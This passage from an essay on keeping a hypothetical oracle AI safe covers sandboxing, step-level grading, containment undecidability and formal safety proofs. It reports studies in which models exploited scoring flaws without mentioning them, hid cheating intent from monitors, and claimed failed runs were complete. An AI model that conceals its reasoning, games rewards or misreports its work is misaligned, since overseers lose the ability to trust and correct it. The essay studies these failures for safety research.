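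Even checking a proof can give the oracle a way to act, because a Lean file can run programs while a computer compiles it. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines of AI-written Lean code, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because it could in theory delete all his files. Lean's new checking command uses a sandbox by default. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which uses AI agents to write proofs about the timing of software, runs its final audit as a separate process, so nothing the agents did to their own copy of the proof assistant can affect the result. An oracle's designers would need both precautions, because the program that opens the proof is the first thing the oracle can reach outside its box.

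### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Most questions have no formal proof, but an oracle can still explain its reasoning in ordinary language, and developers can reward good steps as well as correct answers. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues ran an early test of this on school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers as rewarding steps, but faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer when two mistakes cancel out. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.4% contained faulty reasoning in their best system, which used feedback on the steps, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work.

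In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a grader on about 800,000 human ratings of individual steps in solutions to math problems. When used to choose among 1,860 attempts at each problem, the grader picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained on final answers. Checking the steps therefore also improved the answers, at least for mathematics that people could follow. Both graders were neural networks, so they could have weaknesses that a fixed set of rules would not.

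An oracle may give valid steps that misdescribe how it reached its answer. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku examined how the model adds 36 and 59. When asked to explain its correct answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. The network had instead estimated the sum in one pathway and worked out the last digit in another.

This matters more when the unstated method is one the designers would forbid. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions, then selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings with a deliberate flaw in the scoring. The models learned to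 exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

Developers could punish a model for stating a bad plan, but this may only teach it to leave the plan out of its written reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, using a model that cheated on programming tasks. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. A river oracle rewarded for respectable-looking steps would have the same incentive to omit the command to the dam.

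More recent work also shows this gap. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 test of scientific tasks in which three quarters of the failed runs in one set-up still ended with a message that the work was complete. They note that the models tested are already out of date. Newer ones may report their work more accurately.

Even Lean can't check an explanation written in English. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change its meaning until Lean accepts the result. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, and that its Lean version doesn't match the written one. Such a mismatch doesn't invalidate the Lean proof, but readers who want to know *why* the theorem is true can't assume that the written proof is correct.

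### Can a program decide whether another program is safe?

The oracle's answers and the steps behind them don't show what else it did. The designers might hope to find out whether it could do harm before they switch it on, by using a program that reads its code.

No program can do this for all code. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a checker could always decide this correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker is wrong about that program, so a perfect checker can't exist. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. It doesn't apply to properties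 of a program's text, such as its length.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, apply the same reasoning to harm. For any program T and input I, they build a new program with two instructions. With a dam as the harm, it would be:

1. Run T on I.
2. Open the dam.

Running T is harmless, since in their model it has no contact with the outside world. The new program therefore opens the dam if and only if T stops. A checker that could always recognise a harmful program could also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. They conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence with certainty, even in principle.

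### Accepting only programs that come with a proof

The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that has to classify *every* program correctly, which is more than the designers need. Some programs, such as one that prints "yes" and stops, are easy to classify. The designers can reject every program that doesn't come with a proof of safety, including many that are safe, and run only the rest. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) proposed this arrangement for ordinary software. Whoever supplies a program also supplies the proof, and the user's computer only has to check it.

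The theorem does show that some safe programs have no proof of their safety, so under this policy the designers can never use them. If every safe program had a proof, a checker could alternate between searching for one and simulating the program to see whether it opens the dam. One of the two would eventually succeed, so the checker could classify every program, which the theorem rules out.

Busy beavers, an example from Alfonseca and colleagues, show the difference between deciding every case and deciding one. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols before stopping as any program of its size can. No general method can identify them. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the record for programs with five internal states was 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state programs were unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state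 cases with a machine-checked proof and confirmed the record, though the general problem remains undecidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply, arguing that formal proofs work only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, whereas a superintelligence would run general programs and take the state of the world as its input. This seems too strong. Lean's con-leche kernel has been proved never to accept a contradiction, whatever file it is given, even one written by a hostile AI. That proof was possible because "never accepts a contradiction" has an exact meaning. A more powerful proof system would not give "never harms anybody" the exact meaning it lacks.

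### What a safety proof has to assume

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out how such proofs might work for AI systems. Their approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification *in that model*. How much of the world the model has to include depends on what the designers want to prove:

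| What the proof shows | What it has to model | How the town could flood anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The program never asks for a network connection | The programming language and operating system | The circuits act as a radio |
| No signal leaves the machine except the answer | The processor, memory and wiring | A chip differs from its design |
| Nothing the oracle does raises the river | The machine, the people and the river | The engineer reacts in a way the model leaves out |

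Proofs of the kind in the top row have become much more practical. In October 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a machine-checked proof that covers a whole program running under Linux on an ordinary type of processor. The proof concerns the machine code, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs. Leip's team used AI models guided by experts, and believes this is the first published proof of its kind.

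But the proof describes a model of the processor, and real processors do things that such models omit. In 2018 researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which let a program work out secret data by timing certain operations. The affected processors followed their published instruction sets, which did not cover timing.

A proof about a neural network is harder, because nobody wrote the network's procedure or can simply read it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower limits on how often very small language-model-style networks correctly find the largest number in a short list. Trying every possible input gives the tightest limit, but the work grows enormously with the length of the list. Shorter proofs required an understanding of how the network works, and small unexplained errors added up until the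 guarantee became weak. This was an early attempt on a tiny task, and AI systems have since become far better at writing proofs. Proving that a large network contains no optimiser with plans for a dam is still a long way off, partly because researchers would first have to define such an optimiser.

Designers could prove properties of the software around the network without explaining the network itself. For example, they could prove that the software passes the network's output only to the checker, whatever that output is. Such a proof assumes nothing about how the network behaves, so it holds even if training has produced an inner optimiser. This amounts to boxing the oracle with software proven to have no gaps, and it still relies on the hardware matching the model used in the proof. It looks like the most promising use of safety proofs for an oracle, because people can define what it means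 to pass output only to the checker.

### Questions that a checked oracle can't answer

Confining the oracle to methods that can be checked leaves far fewer questions it can answer. Whether a river will rise above three metres tomorrow is not a theorem, so no proof can settle it. Nor can a checker determine from a drug's formula whether the drug will cure a patient.

Some practical questions have checkable answers. The town could give the oracle a map of its roads and ask for a plan to move 10,000 people out within two hours. Finding a good plan may be very hard, but a simple program can add up the traffic on each road and confirm that the plan works on the map, though not that the bridge will stay open.

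The town could also turn part of its flood problem into mathematics by asking for a program to control the dam's gates, with a proof that the river in the town's flood model stays below three metres for any rainfall up to some limit. The program would not contain a forecast from the oracle, so nobody would have to trust one. The flood model would still have to be accurate, but people can test it against past floods without the oracle's help. Arbital's doubt about the usefulness of proofs seems less compelling now that AI systems can write a program and prove that it does what people specified, as Claude did with con-leche.

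But a program is a much longer answer than a lamp, and people would run it on the gates of a real dam. The proof covers only the properties the town wrote down. A program could keep the river below three metres by emptying the reservoir in spring, which would leave the town without water in August.
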